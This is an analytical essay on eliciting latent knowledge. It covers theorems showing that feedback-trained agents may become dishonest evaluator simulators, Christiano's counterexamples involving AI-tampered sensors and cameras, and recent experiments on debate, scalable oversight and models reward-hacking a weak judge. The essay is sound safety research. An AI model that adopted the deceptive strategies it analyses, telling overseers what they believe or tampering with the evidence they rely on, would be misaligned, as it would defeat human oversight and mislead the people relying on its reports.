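Even where Theorem 4.1 applies, it proves only that honest and truthful policies coincide. The agent might not be trying to be honest or truthful. Richens and Everitt take the agent's utility function as given, but in ELK the developers don't know what goal training has produced.

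Friedl and colleagues therefore define goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two utility functions, $U$ and $\tilde U$, if both have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. The two diverge substantially if, on some distribution, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde U$ performs very badly as measured by $U$.

According to Lemma 1, if a training strategy may output any robustly capable agent, then in such an environment it may output one that pursues $\tilde U$ on new distributions. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues take an agent that is optimal for $\tilde U$ everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for $U$ throughout training, so the strategy may output it. On the distribution where the two functions diverge, it competently pursues $\tilde U$ instead of $U$.

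They apply this to an agent that checks code. A human engineer looks at snippets, decides whether each is correct, and rewards the agent for agreeing. In the diagram, $Y$ is whether the code is correct, $D$ is the agent's answer, and $E$ is the engineer's evaluation, which depends on what the engineer can see. In training, the snippets are easy and the engineer can tell whether they are correct. Later snippets contain subtle failures that the engineer misses, so $Y$ is hidden from the engineer.

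The best that an evaluator can do is to reward answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. Writing $p_E(v)$ for the probability that the true diagram $\mathcal{M}^*$ gives to the value $v$ in light of what the evaluator observes, the utility function is

$$U(E,D)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p_E(D)=\max_{v}\,p_E(v),\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is almost the formula for an honest answer, except that it uses the evaluator's observations and the true diagram. It therefore assumes that the evaluator understands the world perfectly and lacks only information, which Friedl and colleagues admit is still too optimistic. They define an evaluation simulator as an agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess. The human simulator is the special case where the evaluator is a person, but the definition also covers a committee or another AI model.

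By Theorem 5.1, if evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the most likely evaluation differs from the most likely truth. The training utility rewards matching the evaluator, so the optimal answer on those questions is the evaluator's wrong one, and a robustly capable agent gives the optimal answer by definition. The agent knows that another answer is more likely to be true, so it is not giving its best guess.

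That last step relies on Theorem 4.1, so the proof also needs the theorem's conditions. Good performance in training is not enough. The agent must also handle every mixture of local interventions, and its observations must determine the answer. Otherwise it might share the evaluator's mistake, and its wrong answer would be honest. Friedl and colleagues also state that the agent "is the evaluation simulator", but the argument establishes this only for the training distributions.

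Under Theorem 5.2, the impossibility result, a training strategy may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent if two conditions hold. The strategy must be indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, and the evaluator must never make a mistake in training but make one on at least one distribution outside it. The proof compares a utility function that rewards the most probable truth with one that rewards agreeing with the evaluator. Both have the same optimal policies as long as the evaluator is right, but they reward different answers on the distribution where it errs. The theorem then follows from Lemma 1.

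### What the impossibility theorem leaves open

Friedl and colleagues state their result too broadly in the abstract, where they say that no training strategy using feedback on behaviour alone can produce an honest agent with certainty, even if the feedback is perfect. The theorem also requires the strategy to be indifferent, a condition that the abstract omits but their conclusion includes. A method that grades only answers, but whose optimiser happens to find the direct translator every time, would be a counterexample to the claim in the abstract but not to the theorem.

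Much therefore depends on their formal definition of "indifferent", which is that, for all the developers know, the algorithm may output either agent. Given that premise, the conclusion that it may output the bad one isn't surprising. The proof also shows that the bad agent exists, that it is optimal everywhere in training, and that a single distribution on which the evaluator errs is enough to separate it from the honest one. Christiano and colleagues had argued for roughly these premises by example in 2021.

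"May output" is also much weaker than "will output". A method that yields an honest agent in 999 runs out of 1,000 and a simulator in the other would satisfy the theorem, and so would a method with the proportions reversed. The proof gives no evidence about which is closer to the truth. The theorem would not apply to developers who knew that their method had an inductive bias towards honest agents, because they would not be indifferent. It would also not apply if they added a penalty that applies only to the simulator, or if they gave feedback on the model's internal state as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a network's internals, to provide feedback.

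Asking more questions of the same kind does not solve the problem unless they cover every situation in which the evaluator would go wrong. Developers who could check all of those would have little need for ELK. The theorem is also relevant to more recent proposals. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a language model on examples with oversight of varying quality, telling it how good the oversight is for each one, and in deployment asking for the answer that an ideal evaluator would want. But no ideal evaluator supplied any of the training labels. A model that learned to simulate the best evaluator in its training data would also fit those labels, so the method depends on the model extrapolating in the intended way. It may well do so, but the feedback alone does not guarantee it.

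Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables, which rules out ontology mismatch. They restrict questions to the values of those variables, and assume that both sides understand each question in the same way. These assumptions strengthen the impossibility theorem in one respect, because the ambiguity remains even when nothing needs translating. However, they seriously limit Theorem 4.1. The two nets for the vault had hardly any variables in common, so the definition of an honest answer, as it stands, would not apply to them.

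The shared variables also matter for inductive bias. Christiano feared that the human simulator might be simpler than the direct translator, because the direct translator needs a translation that may be very complicated. If both sides share their variables, that reason no longer applies, and an ordinary preference for simplicity might favour the honest agent. Theorem 5.2 does not capture this difference because its indifference assumption rules out any such preference.

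### Systematic errors and random ones

Theorem 5.2 assumes perfect feedback, and Theorem 5.1 shows that some kinds of imperfect feedback are worse. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that a single wrong label can rule out "tell the truth" and leave only "say what the questioner thinks is true".

An error has this effect only if the model can predict it. Take the 1,000 training scenes in the vault again, and suppose that five labels are wrong because someone pressed the wrong key at random. The direct translator and the human simulator both disagree with those five labels. The human simulator does so because it gives the conclusion a person would reach, and the person had reached the right one before mistyping it. Now suppose instead that in five scenes a thief has used a mirror to hide the empty pedestal, so everybody who watches the footage believes the diamond is there. The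 human simulator then agrees with all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator still disagrees with five.

The table adds a mild preference for the direct translator, equal in weight to three wrong answers. This preference can come from inductive bias or a penalty.

| Wrong labels in 1,000 scenes | Direct translator disagrees with | Human simulator disagrees with | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
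| None | 0 | 0 | direct translator |
| 5 random slips | 5 | 5 | direct translator |
| 2 mirror tricks | 2 | 0 | direct translator |
| 5 mirror tricks | 5 | 0 | human simulator |

Without the preference, the first two rows would be ties, and even one mirror trick would tip the balance towards the human simulator.

Errors can also fall between these extremes. Suppose people misjudge a recognisable type of scene 20% of the time. A reporter that has to say "yes" or "no" still does best by telling the truth, since the label is right more often than not. But if the reporter states probabilities and training uses the usual logarithmic loss, it does best by giving the truth a probability of only 80%. Its average loss on those scenes is then about 0.50, compared with $-(0.8\ln 0.99+0.2\ln 0.01)\approx0.93$ if it is 99% confident in the truth. The logarithmic loss is a proper scoring rule, but here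 it scores forecasts of the label, so it rewards accurate predictions of what people will say.

Whether a mistake in the feedback is random depends on what the model can see. In Arbital's banana-peel example, the accident is random to a model that sees only the object on the pedestal, but a model that also sees the control room floor can predict it. More capable models will probably find patterns in more of the mistakes, so an error rate that is harmless today may become harmful.

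*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) provides some experimental evidence for the distinction. In its experiments, a weak model labels data and a stronger one, the student, learns from those labels. In one synthetic test, the weak supervisor and the student were both simple classifiers trained on a GPT-4-family model's internal representation of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student ended up barely more accurate than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor's labels much more often than those labels were right.

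The experimenters then replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, and the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to the output of a supervisor that the student could copy, the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had learned to ignore the random errors but still reproduced the systematic ones.

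A further test made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's opinion to each prompt. On the original tasks, the student closed around 20% of the gap between the supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. With the opinion in the prompt, it closed 0.2%. When training included an extra loss term that reduces the copying of errors, the student closed around 80% of the gap on the original tasks, but less than 5% with the opinion in the prompt.

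The weak supervisors in these tests made far more errors than a careful team of people would make about scenes it had chosen for clarity. We can therefore infer little from the results about how a strong model would respond to one error in a million. But the results support the claim that the number of errors matters less than whether the student can predict them.

### Living with a few errors

Christiano and colleagues concede that, in a sense, the direct translator needs labels with no systematic errors. They describe several ways to get close to that, or to make the remaining errors less harmful.

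The easiest option is to stop penalising harmless differences. If a reporter has to predict the exact words of a human answer, it gains an advantage by imitating the people who write the answers, because it can then reproduce their arbitrary habits. Christiano and colleagues would instead generate an alternative to each answer and impose a loss of 1 if the reporter's answer is unambiguously worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise. An honest answer should then almost never incur a loss. One weakness is that answers about uncertain events are rarely unambiguously worse. If the diamond stays where it is, a forecast that gave this a 10% chance isn't unambiguously worse than one that gave it 90%. Christiano and colleagues think this can be overcome, for example by drawing many samples from the predictor and having people judge the answers about each one.

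People can also be confident and wrong, as with the mirror. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose training an AI critic to point out how a judgement might be mistaken. If the critic raises doubts, people can decline to judge, and the scene drops out of the training data. This does no damage as long as enough scenes remain that people are sure about. An AI that can predict both the truth and what people will conclude should find the flaws relatively easily. But a sufficiently sophisticated critic might be able to make people doubt anything, so this remedy assumes some other method of keeping the critic in check.

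A larger dataset needs more accurate labels to be free of errors. With $n$ labels and an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the chance of having no errors is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, or about $e^{-n\varepsilon}$. A billion labels with an average of one error per billion have only about a 37% chance of containing no errors, while 10,000 labels with an error rate of one in 100,000 have about a 90% chance. Methods that learn from less data would therefore help a great deal. But Christiano and colleagues warn against reducing the data needed by letting the reporter share the predictor's parameters, because this might make it easier to reuse the predictor's knowledge of people. They also expect the reporter to need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where honest translation is complicated compared with the predictor.

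Labeling a billion examples with extreme care would be too expensive. But if a handful of labels determine which reporter training finds, those few should have an unusually large influence on the reporter's answers in situations where the two reporters disagree. Developers could set aside some of those situations, trace which training examples most affect the answers, and then discard those examples or relabel them much more carefully. Relabeling would only help if careful people can detect the trick, so for a mirror that fools everyone, discarding the scene is safer.

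Christiano and colleagues consider errors the lesser problem, partly because they see many promising ways to deal with them. Their main reason is that the baseline method could produce the human simulator even with perfect labels. Changing the method to prevent that may require a different kind of data, so it is hard to say in advance what perfect data would be. If developers found a method that favours the direct translator when all labels are right, it would still do so with a small number of wrong labels, like the two mirror tricks in the table, but nobody can say how many before having such a method.

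This is compatible with Theorem 5.1, even though a single learnable mistake is decisive there, because the theorem applies to agents that earn every available point of the training utility. A method with a strong enough preference for honesty would give up a few points. Yudkowsky is less confident that such a preference would last. On Arbital he is hopeful about contemporary machine learning, but expects that a sufficiently intelligent system might evade a ban on modelling the labeller. It could learn properties of the strawberry so complicated that they amount to a model of the person looking at it, and this would fit the labels better than any honest concept of a strawberry.

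## Repairs that improve the labels

One way to repair the baseline method is to add training scenes that would fool an observer but that somebody else can label correctly. Training would then favour the direct translator, because it would get these scenes right where the human simulator would not. Christiano and colleagues tried three increasingly ambitious ways of getting such labels. They found a new bad reporter each time, even assuming the labels contained no errors.

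### Labels from the person who planned the tampering

Suppose a trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then writes down what really happened. The operator has an advantage over the observers. The operator starts from the desired effect, looks for an idea that would achieve it, and builds the plan around that idea. In ARC's example, the camera has 100 software vulnerabilities that a human could think of if they looked. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was used, and concludes that the camera is fine.

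If the observer's three ideas are drawn at random from the hundred, they include number 9 only 3% of the time, so a reporter that simulates the observer would get about 97% of these scenes wrong. The direct translator reports the predictor's conclusion about the camera, so it is wrong only if the operator has fooled the predictor too.

However, the operator's trick uses no concept that the observer lacks, so the observer would understand it if the operator explained it. A bad reporter could therefore still reason with the human's Bayes net, but search it far more thoroughly than any person would. It would check all 100 vulnerabilities, find number 9, and match the operator's label.

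Perfect inference of this kind is infeasible. For example, an operator could encrypt a message, and an equally clever observer might need exponential time to decrypt it. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume only that the reporter does the best inference it can. They argue that if the predictor correctly forecasts normal footage during a hack, it must have identified the vulnerability, so a reporter doing its best will identify it too. If the predictor misses the vulnerability, the direct translator also gives the wrong answer. Either way, no training scene favours the direct translator.

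The new reporter fails later, when the vault's AI exploits something missing from the human's net. For example, the AI might use a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look innocuous to people. The predictor may represent this fact, but people can't find it by reasoning with human concepts, however long they try.

A reporter trained on operators' labels could predict the answers of an operator who doesn't know about the transistor trick, even if that operator used it. A human could only have hit on that action sequence by accident, and would be as surprised by the result as everybody else. Christiano and colleagues concede that an accident is not the most likely explanation for such a sequence. A better one might be that somebody has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI is now making the decisions. They still think the reporter could very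 plausibly generalise by predicting a surprised operator, since it never saw anything so improbable in training.

This counterexample seems sound, but the bad reporter has to rediscover with human concepts everything that the predictor found with its own. The direct translator can just read the result from the predictor's state. If the bad reporter's search ever falls short, its answers will disagree with the operator's labels. Even if the search never falls short, developers could penalise the computation it takes.

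### Labels from people with AI assistants

If people mislabel examples because they lack some concepts, they could learn those concepts. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world, including reading, arguing and running experiments. People do this too slowly to keep up with a fast-learning AI, so other AI systems would have to do much of it and explain the results.

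Those assistants might also be dishonest. Several proposals try to prevent this, including debate, where two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, and amplification, where a person answers a hard question by splitting it up and giving the pieces to AI assistants. Roughly, both train AI systems only on tasks that people can break down into pieces small enough for a human to check. Christiano and colleagues think these proposals have many potential problems, but assume for the sake of argument that they all work and that the assistants honestly explain what they find.

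An operator with such assistants could learn about the transistors, use the trick in training, and label the scene correctly. A reporter that reasons only with the original human concepts would get that scene wrong, no matter how thorough it was.

The breaker replies that gradient descent may acquire knowledge with less effort than science does. Gradient descent changes a network's parameters in whatever direction improves its predictions, while people accept changes they understand, so there is no particular reason why both should need the same effort to acquire the same knowledge. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts how proteins fold, with a model that can explain why a given protein folds as it does. The model that explains folding could easily take much more compute to train.

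A solution to ELK must use only slightly more resources than the unaligned benchmark. If explaining everything the predictor knows would take ten times the resources used to train it, developers have to stop before they have explained everything. The bad reporter then does its best inference in the best human-understandable model they can produce within that limit. It matches every label in training but misses tampering that relies on the knowledge left unexplained.

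This reply is weaker than the last one because it depends on an empirical claim about efficiency, which Christiano and colleagues say only looks plausible. A builder could win the round by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, but they do not see how to show this. The reply also depends on the competitiveness requirement. During the prize contest, someone asked whether assistance would solve ELK if computation were unlimited. The answer was a guess that it probably wouldn't, at least not without a lot more work, but that the counterexamples would get weirder.

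### Labels from people who adopt the best available model

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains imitative generalisation, a proposal for giving people what a model has learned through gradient descent without waiting for scientists to rediscover it.

Let $z$ be a proposed change to people's picture of the world, such as a set of notes on how transistors behave. A network learns to imitate how people with AI assistants would predict an outcome $y$ from a situation $x$ if they accepted $z$. A search then looks for the notes that lead to the best predictions, with a penalty for notes that people find implausible. In symbols, with $P_H$ for the imitated human judgements, it looks for

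$$z^*=\arg\max_z\Big[\log P_H(z)+\sum_i\log P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z)\Big].$$

For example, suppose people give the notes on transistors only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, which lowers the score by $\ln 1000\approx6.9$. In each of 500 video clips, they give the actual outcome a probability of 95% with the notes and 90% without. This raises the score by $500\ln(0.95/0.90)\approx27$, so the search selects the notes.

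One could instead ask a predictor to explain itself and penalise explanations that sound suspicious, but those explanations wouldn't have to match its real reasoning. In imitative generalisation, the predictions come from the notes, so leaving something important out of the notes makes the predictions worse. The method is still more of a research idea than an algorithm. Nobody knows, for instance, how to calculate the plausibility of a huge set of notes whose parts interact in complicated ways.

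If it works, people get the best model possible within the budget, whether or not scientists would have found it. They can use that model to operate the vault and label the results. Doing so defeats a reporter limited to what people could have learned through science.

The new difficulty is that the notes have to leave familiar concepts intact. People could add a theory of transistors and still know what "diamond" and "robber" mean. But the model that predicts best might have no nodes for diamonds or robbers. Or it might use the old names with different meanings, which is worse if nobody notices. People could then predict the footage extremely well but would have no way to label anything except the footage.

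Christiano and colleagues think some progress is still possible. They imagine aliens handing us the code of the simulation we live in, along with the program that renders it as video. Discovering those rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but finding ourselves in the running code might take perhaps only a few years, and the right correspondence between the code and our world might then be obvious. The builder would still have to describe how people would recognise that correspondence for any model they might receive. Until the builder does so, people still face the original problem of working out whether an unfamiliar model that predicts well contains a diamond.

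### What an ontology mismatch is

The direct translator fills in each node $h$ of the human's net by applying some function $f$ to the predictor's nodes $v_1,\dots,v_n$:

$$h=f(v_1,\dots,v_n).$$

If the two ontologies match, $f$ copies one node or combines a few in an obvious way. In an ontology mismatch, the correct $f$ has to combine many nodes or takes a long time to describe. Mismatch is a matter of degree, and ARC sets no threshold for it.

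The definition assumes that a correct $f$ exists and allows for the AI being able to find it. An AI that had worked out a strange new physics could probably relate it to tables and chairs, much as physicists relate quantum mechanics to everyday objects. The worry is that training won't favor a reporter that uses this translation over one that simulates a human if both earn the same score.

In the simplest examples, the predictor uses lower-level concepts than ours. People think about solid objects and fluids, while the AI models atoms, just as the predictor in the Game of Life example modelled individual cells. Christiano and colleagues find this picture useful but don't expect it to be the usual case. If it did occur, it would probably be relatively easy to deal with, because scientists are good at working out how small structures make up large ones, and a suitable regulariser might pick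 out the translation between the AI's concepts and ours.

A predictor could also use higher-level concepts that we lack. For instance, it might forecast the distant future from principles about memes and societies that don't refer to what any individual believes or wants. One could still derive claims about individuals from those principles. The AI should also be good at predicting what people will say, but a human simulator needs that ability too.

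Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where the predictor's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and may not look like concepts to us. The predictor might mix rules about how to think with beliefs about the world, or reason directly from a mass of correlations without any hierarchy. Such cases are hard to describe, almost by definition. Their main evidence for these mismatches in 2021 was that people could recognise some of the computations inside large language models but could not recognise many others. They also thought these models might think mostly in human concepts that researchers had yet to find.

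*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls the task of finding $f$ "ontology identification" when the predictor does inference in a probabilistic model like these nets. Real predictors might also contain learning or goal-directed processes of their own, which raise further problems. The paper leaves open whether ontology identification makes up 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK or only 5%.

### More sensors and better experiments

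One can show people more of the world instead of teaching them new concepts. Several researchers proposed this after reading the Alignment Research Center's work, and Christiano responded in its *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. He claimed only that his counterexamples were possible and did not estimate how likely they were.

One proposal is to install extra sensors whose readings the predictor never has to forecast. People check those readings before they label a scene, so they sometimes notice tampering that the main camera missed. But the reporter could learn to predict all the sensors' readings and what a person would conclude from the full set. It might detect the extra sensors or infer their locations from the developers' past behaviour. When uncertain, it can predict what a hypothetical sensor would show.

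The proposal's author answered that developers control the training data and could leave out everything that hints at the new sensors. Training that ended before anyone installed them would be unlikely to produce a policy designed to fool those particular sensors. This is a good practical precaution, but it doesn't remove the counterexample, because a predictor that models people well may still infer that they would hide a sensor somewhere.

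Developers could also place sensors at random, train a model to predict each sensor's reading from its description, and then have it predict what many sensors they never built would have shown. But every description in training belongs to a real sensor. If the model can tell that a described sensor doesn't exist, it might reasonably treat the description as evidence that something odd has happened to the dataset, and predict accordingly. The proposal includes a way to prevent this. Developers would film the vault without a microphone, mount one and repeat the same filming, then train the model to predict the microphone's recording from the first film. This rewards the model for predicting what an absent sensor would have recorded.

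This doesn't help if no sensor could reveal the tampering. In an extreme case, tiny machines have replaced everything in the room and imitate it under any test. If someone breaks an egg, the machines produce the cracking sound and the yolk. In a less extreme case, the vault's AI might search for sensors and tamper with each one it finds. The correct prediction for a hypothetical sensor might then be the faked reading, since the AI would have found and tampered with that sensor too.

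Another AI could design an experiment after the fact. For example, it could guide the owner through building an X-ray machine that shows the room is empty. This fails if the tampering also affects the equipment that carries out or records the experiment. The owner might insist on using the same sensors and actuators as the vault's AI, hoping that the AI needs them in working order. But the AI may have built other tools or copies of itself by then. It could also hide the information it needs in fine details of a video that looks harmless to people.

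The experiment might also do the tampering itself. If an AI can make any room look suspicious by interfering with the X-ray machine, a suspicious result means little. One could count steps instead, on the theory that exposing existing tampering takes fewer steps than faking it from scratch. Christiano imagines tampering that takes $10N+100$ steps to carry out and $N$ steps to undo. A job of 200 steps then takes only 10 to expose, so the count works. But a job of 3,100 steps takes 300 to expose, which is longer than faking the evidence in an untouched room with a 200-step job. By this measure, the room with the most elaborate tampering looks safer than a normal one. (The post itself uses a job of 1,100 steps, but by its formula that takes only 100 steps to undo, which is still fewer than 200.)

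The remaining proposal relies on covert tampering being similar to visible tampering. To fake the camera's picture, the AI has to specify what the picture should show. A slightly different specification would produce a physically impossible picture, which anyone would notice. People could then reject the covert plan because it is nearly identical to an obviously bad one, even if they understood neither plan.

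Christiano replies that some plans may stop working if anyone changes them at all. For example, the AI might begin by installing a device that cuts its own power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code computed from them in advance. If someone changes action 34,279 to produce an impossible picture, the AI loses power and no tampering occurs. This example is contrived, but a chaotic environment could have a similar effect if a small change at step 17 altered what was possible at step 140. Selecting against recognisable tampering would then leave the brittle plans in place.

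### The boundary moves and the bad reporter moves with it

These counterexamples share a structure. Let $K$ be the best understanding and evidence that the labelling process can apply to a scene, which might include the operator's memory, the assistants' explanations and the X-ray images. The bad reporter gives the answer that someone with $K$ would give, so it is wrong where the predictor knows something important that $K$ doesn't reveal. A better labelling process enlarges $K$ and leaves fewer such scenes, but the remaining ones can't appear in training with reliable labels, because the labels come from $K$.

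A commenter on the prize contest suggested training the reporter with a sequence of increasingly capable evaluators. Developers would start with one who is easy to fool, penalize the reporter heavily for fooling them, and repeat with slightly stronger evaluators up to the human level, called $H_{100}$. The hope was that the reporter would learn never to deceive anyone. The reply was that it might instead learn to predict where the sequence was heading and answer as $H_{100}$ would from then on. That strategy also fits all the labels, and $H_{100}$ can still lack some of the predictor's knowledge.

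Better labels might still be good enough even if $K$ never covers everything the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues describe a view they had heard from optimists, that ELK will be a problem for superintelligent systems, but that people can use debate and similar methods on weaker systems, and those systems can then help solve it. On this view, better labels have to be good enough only until then.

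Staying ahead for a while is still hard if a search chooses the plans. In the earlier vault example, 20 of the 220 approved plans hid a theft. If better labels expose 18 of those, a plan chosen at random from the remaining 202 would lose the diamond only about 1% of the time. But the search picks the best-looking plan, which is still one of the two remaining thefts. The better labels prevent this only if they also expose those two, or if the search is too weak to find them. A moving boundary therefore works better for plans drawn from ordinary behaviour than for plans selected by strong optimisation.

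### How far assistance moves the boundary today

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI assistance improves people's judgement, though not by much. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one side, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate did better, but a single judge would still give many wrong labels, since guessing would get 50%. The best method for groups, a weighted vote, reached 65.3%.

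People who judge debates can also be manipulated. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 participants judge debates about detective stories in which one side sometimes used rhetorical tricks, such as unnecessary jargon or logical fallacies. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The study used only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in an average debate. But a model trained to win debates would also learn whichever tricks work.

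In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that an AI assistant made people better at checking facts, but that people relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. This is a problem for the plan to let assistants teach people new concepts, because those assistants would mainly provide explanations.

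Results are less consistent when a weaker AI does the judging. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain part of the difference. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker one judged it. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but if debate only helps when the judge checks the critic's claims, that is worrying for ELK, where the judge may be unable to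 check the decisive one.

A less adversarial format might suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, a 2026 paper, two AI advisers resolve their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. With one pair of advisers, this format beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judge but did slightly worse than debate for two stronger judges. It also relies on the advisers not agreeing on something false.

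Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) provide the most direct evidence about training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on mathematics problems, using only the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as reward. Without debate, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when an answer checker supplied the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer checker.

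This is a success for a moving boundary, since the critic came from the same model as the solutions and improved along with them. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues think models will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The researchers measured whether solutions were correct, which doesn't show whether the model reports everything it knows.

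The moving boundary is enough only if assistance keeps up as models improve. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that tested this in four games, including debate and a search for backdoors in code. Debate did best when the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversaw was held fixed, but every method succeeded less often as that system grew stronger. There is also little experience outside the laboratory. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

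## Repairs that favour simple, fast or early-reading reporters

Even if no set of labels can separate the two reporters, they reach their answers in different ways. If the human simulator's procedure has a feature that the direct translator's lacks, developers can penalise that feature.

Christiano and colleagues write all repairs of this kind in the same form, by adding one term to the reporter's training loss:

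$$\text{total loss}=\text{answer loss}+\lambda\,R(q,z,\theta)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $z$ is the predictor's summary of the situation, and $\theta$ is the reporter's parameters. $R$ is the regulariser, and $\lambda$ sets its weight, which is 0.1 in their pseudocode. If all the labels are right, any positive $\lambda$ will break the tie. A few predictable mistakes in the labels would require a larger $\lambda$, but if it is too large, the reporter will give wrong answers to keep its penalty down.

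### Penalising complexity

A human simulator has to contain a full model of how people think the world works, including what causes what and how likely everything is. A direct translator only needs a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables. For example, it doesn't need a model of how burglars usually behave, because the predictor has already computed what the burglars in a given case will do. So the translator might have the shorter description, in which case a penalty on complexity would favour it.

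The version in the pseudocode is the sum of the squared parameters,

$$R_{\text{complexity}}=\sum_i\theta_i^2.$$

Weight decay, which keeps shrinking a network's parameters during training, has much the same effect, and so does stopping training early. Christiano and colleagues expect one counterexample to defeat essentially all of these methods, so they don't choose between them.

They also suggest training a separate reporter for each kind of question, such as where the diamonds are, or even for one exact question. The translator then needs only a few definitions, while the simulator still needs almost the entire human model. Developers could use even a single trustworthy answer to help train a general reporter, by requiring it to agree with the narrow one.

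Christiano had reached the opposite conclusion in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, where he assumed that the simplest way to answer arbitrary questions is to build the human's whole picture of the situation first. That assumption seems reasonable for a general reporter, but much less so for one that answers a single question.

The counterexample is a bigger predictor. Suppose someone asks how many people are in the room. If the predictor models the room as rigid bodies, the translator needs a rule for which bodies are people. If it models molecules, the translator also needs a rule for which molecules make up a body. Atoms and then fields would each add another layer. The human's model stays the same size, so translation eventually takes more parameters than simulation, even for this one question.

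Christiano and colleagues admit that the example is not particularly realistic and that one could not add layers forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. But other kinds of mismatch could have the same effect, and the researchers think translation may already be quite complex for existing deep learning models.

One objection is that the model of the human also grows with the predictor. After the repairs to the labels, the bad reporter has to simulate people who have learned as much as possible from AI assistants, and a bigger predictor comes with more assistance. This weakens the counterexample, which now works only if the complexity of translation grows faster than what people can learn. That complexity may also have a limit. If the predictor's knowledge consists only of what it uses to make forecasts, describing how to read that knowledge shouldn't take much more than describing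 the predictor and the human's concepts. But this limit doesn't help much if the predictor is thousands of times bigger than a model of a person.

Christiano's earlier post gives a reason to expect training to select the simulator. People may form their model of the world roughly by looking for simple accounts that predict well. A training method that favours simplicity would then find that model easily. There is no similar reason to expect it to find the translation $c$, which depends on how two separately formed models happen to correspond.

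The post also considers making the simulator's job more complicated. A simulator has to reproduce the evidence people used, so developers could have AI helpers gather it with increasingly ingenious instruments. Christiano suspected that a simulator could skip most of the details, for instance by predicting the helpers' actions from what it would do in their place. He guessed that the approach would either succeed completely, because nobody could fool the instruments, or give the honest reporter only a modest, fixed advantage.

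### Counting the cost in the Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues use their Game of Life example to compare the two reporters more exactly. In the game, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The predictor uses these rules to work out possible histories of the whole grid, discards those that contradict the observations, and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

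People see only the totals for large blocks, and they explain these totals with five kinds of object. For example, kind A has size 4 and stays still, while kind E has size 13 and moves in a straight line along the grid. Two catch-all categories, "active" and "stable", cover anything else. People know some rules of thumb, such as that an active region becomes stable in 10% of steps and emits an E in 0.1% of them. They reason in the same way as the predictor, but with histories of objects instead of cells.

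Suppose every question asks how likely it is that a certain place contains a certain object at a certain time. The direct translator then needs only a few lines:

```
translator(cell_beliefs, object, place, time):
    pattern = cell_pattern_of(object)
    total = 0
    for history, p in cell_beliefs:
        if history shows pattern at place and time:
            total = total + p
    return total
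```

The human simulator is about as short:

```
simulator(cell_beliefs, object, place, time):
    total = 0
    for history, p in cell_beliefs:
        counts = block_totals(history)
        for story, w in human_beliefs(counts):
            if story has object at place and time:
                total = total + p * w
    return total
```

Nearly all the complexity is in one line of each procedure. The translator needs `cell_pattern_of`, a list of the exact cells that make up each object. The simulator needs `human_beliefs`, which contains everything people believe about how objects behave.

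As the objects get bigger, the list of cells grows in proportion to the number of cells in a pattern. The human's rules grow more slowly, because people describe an object by its size and movement rather than its cells. Writing down that an object has a million cells takes about 20 binary digits, while writing down which cells they are may take a million.

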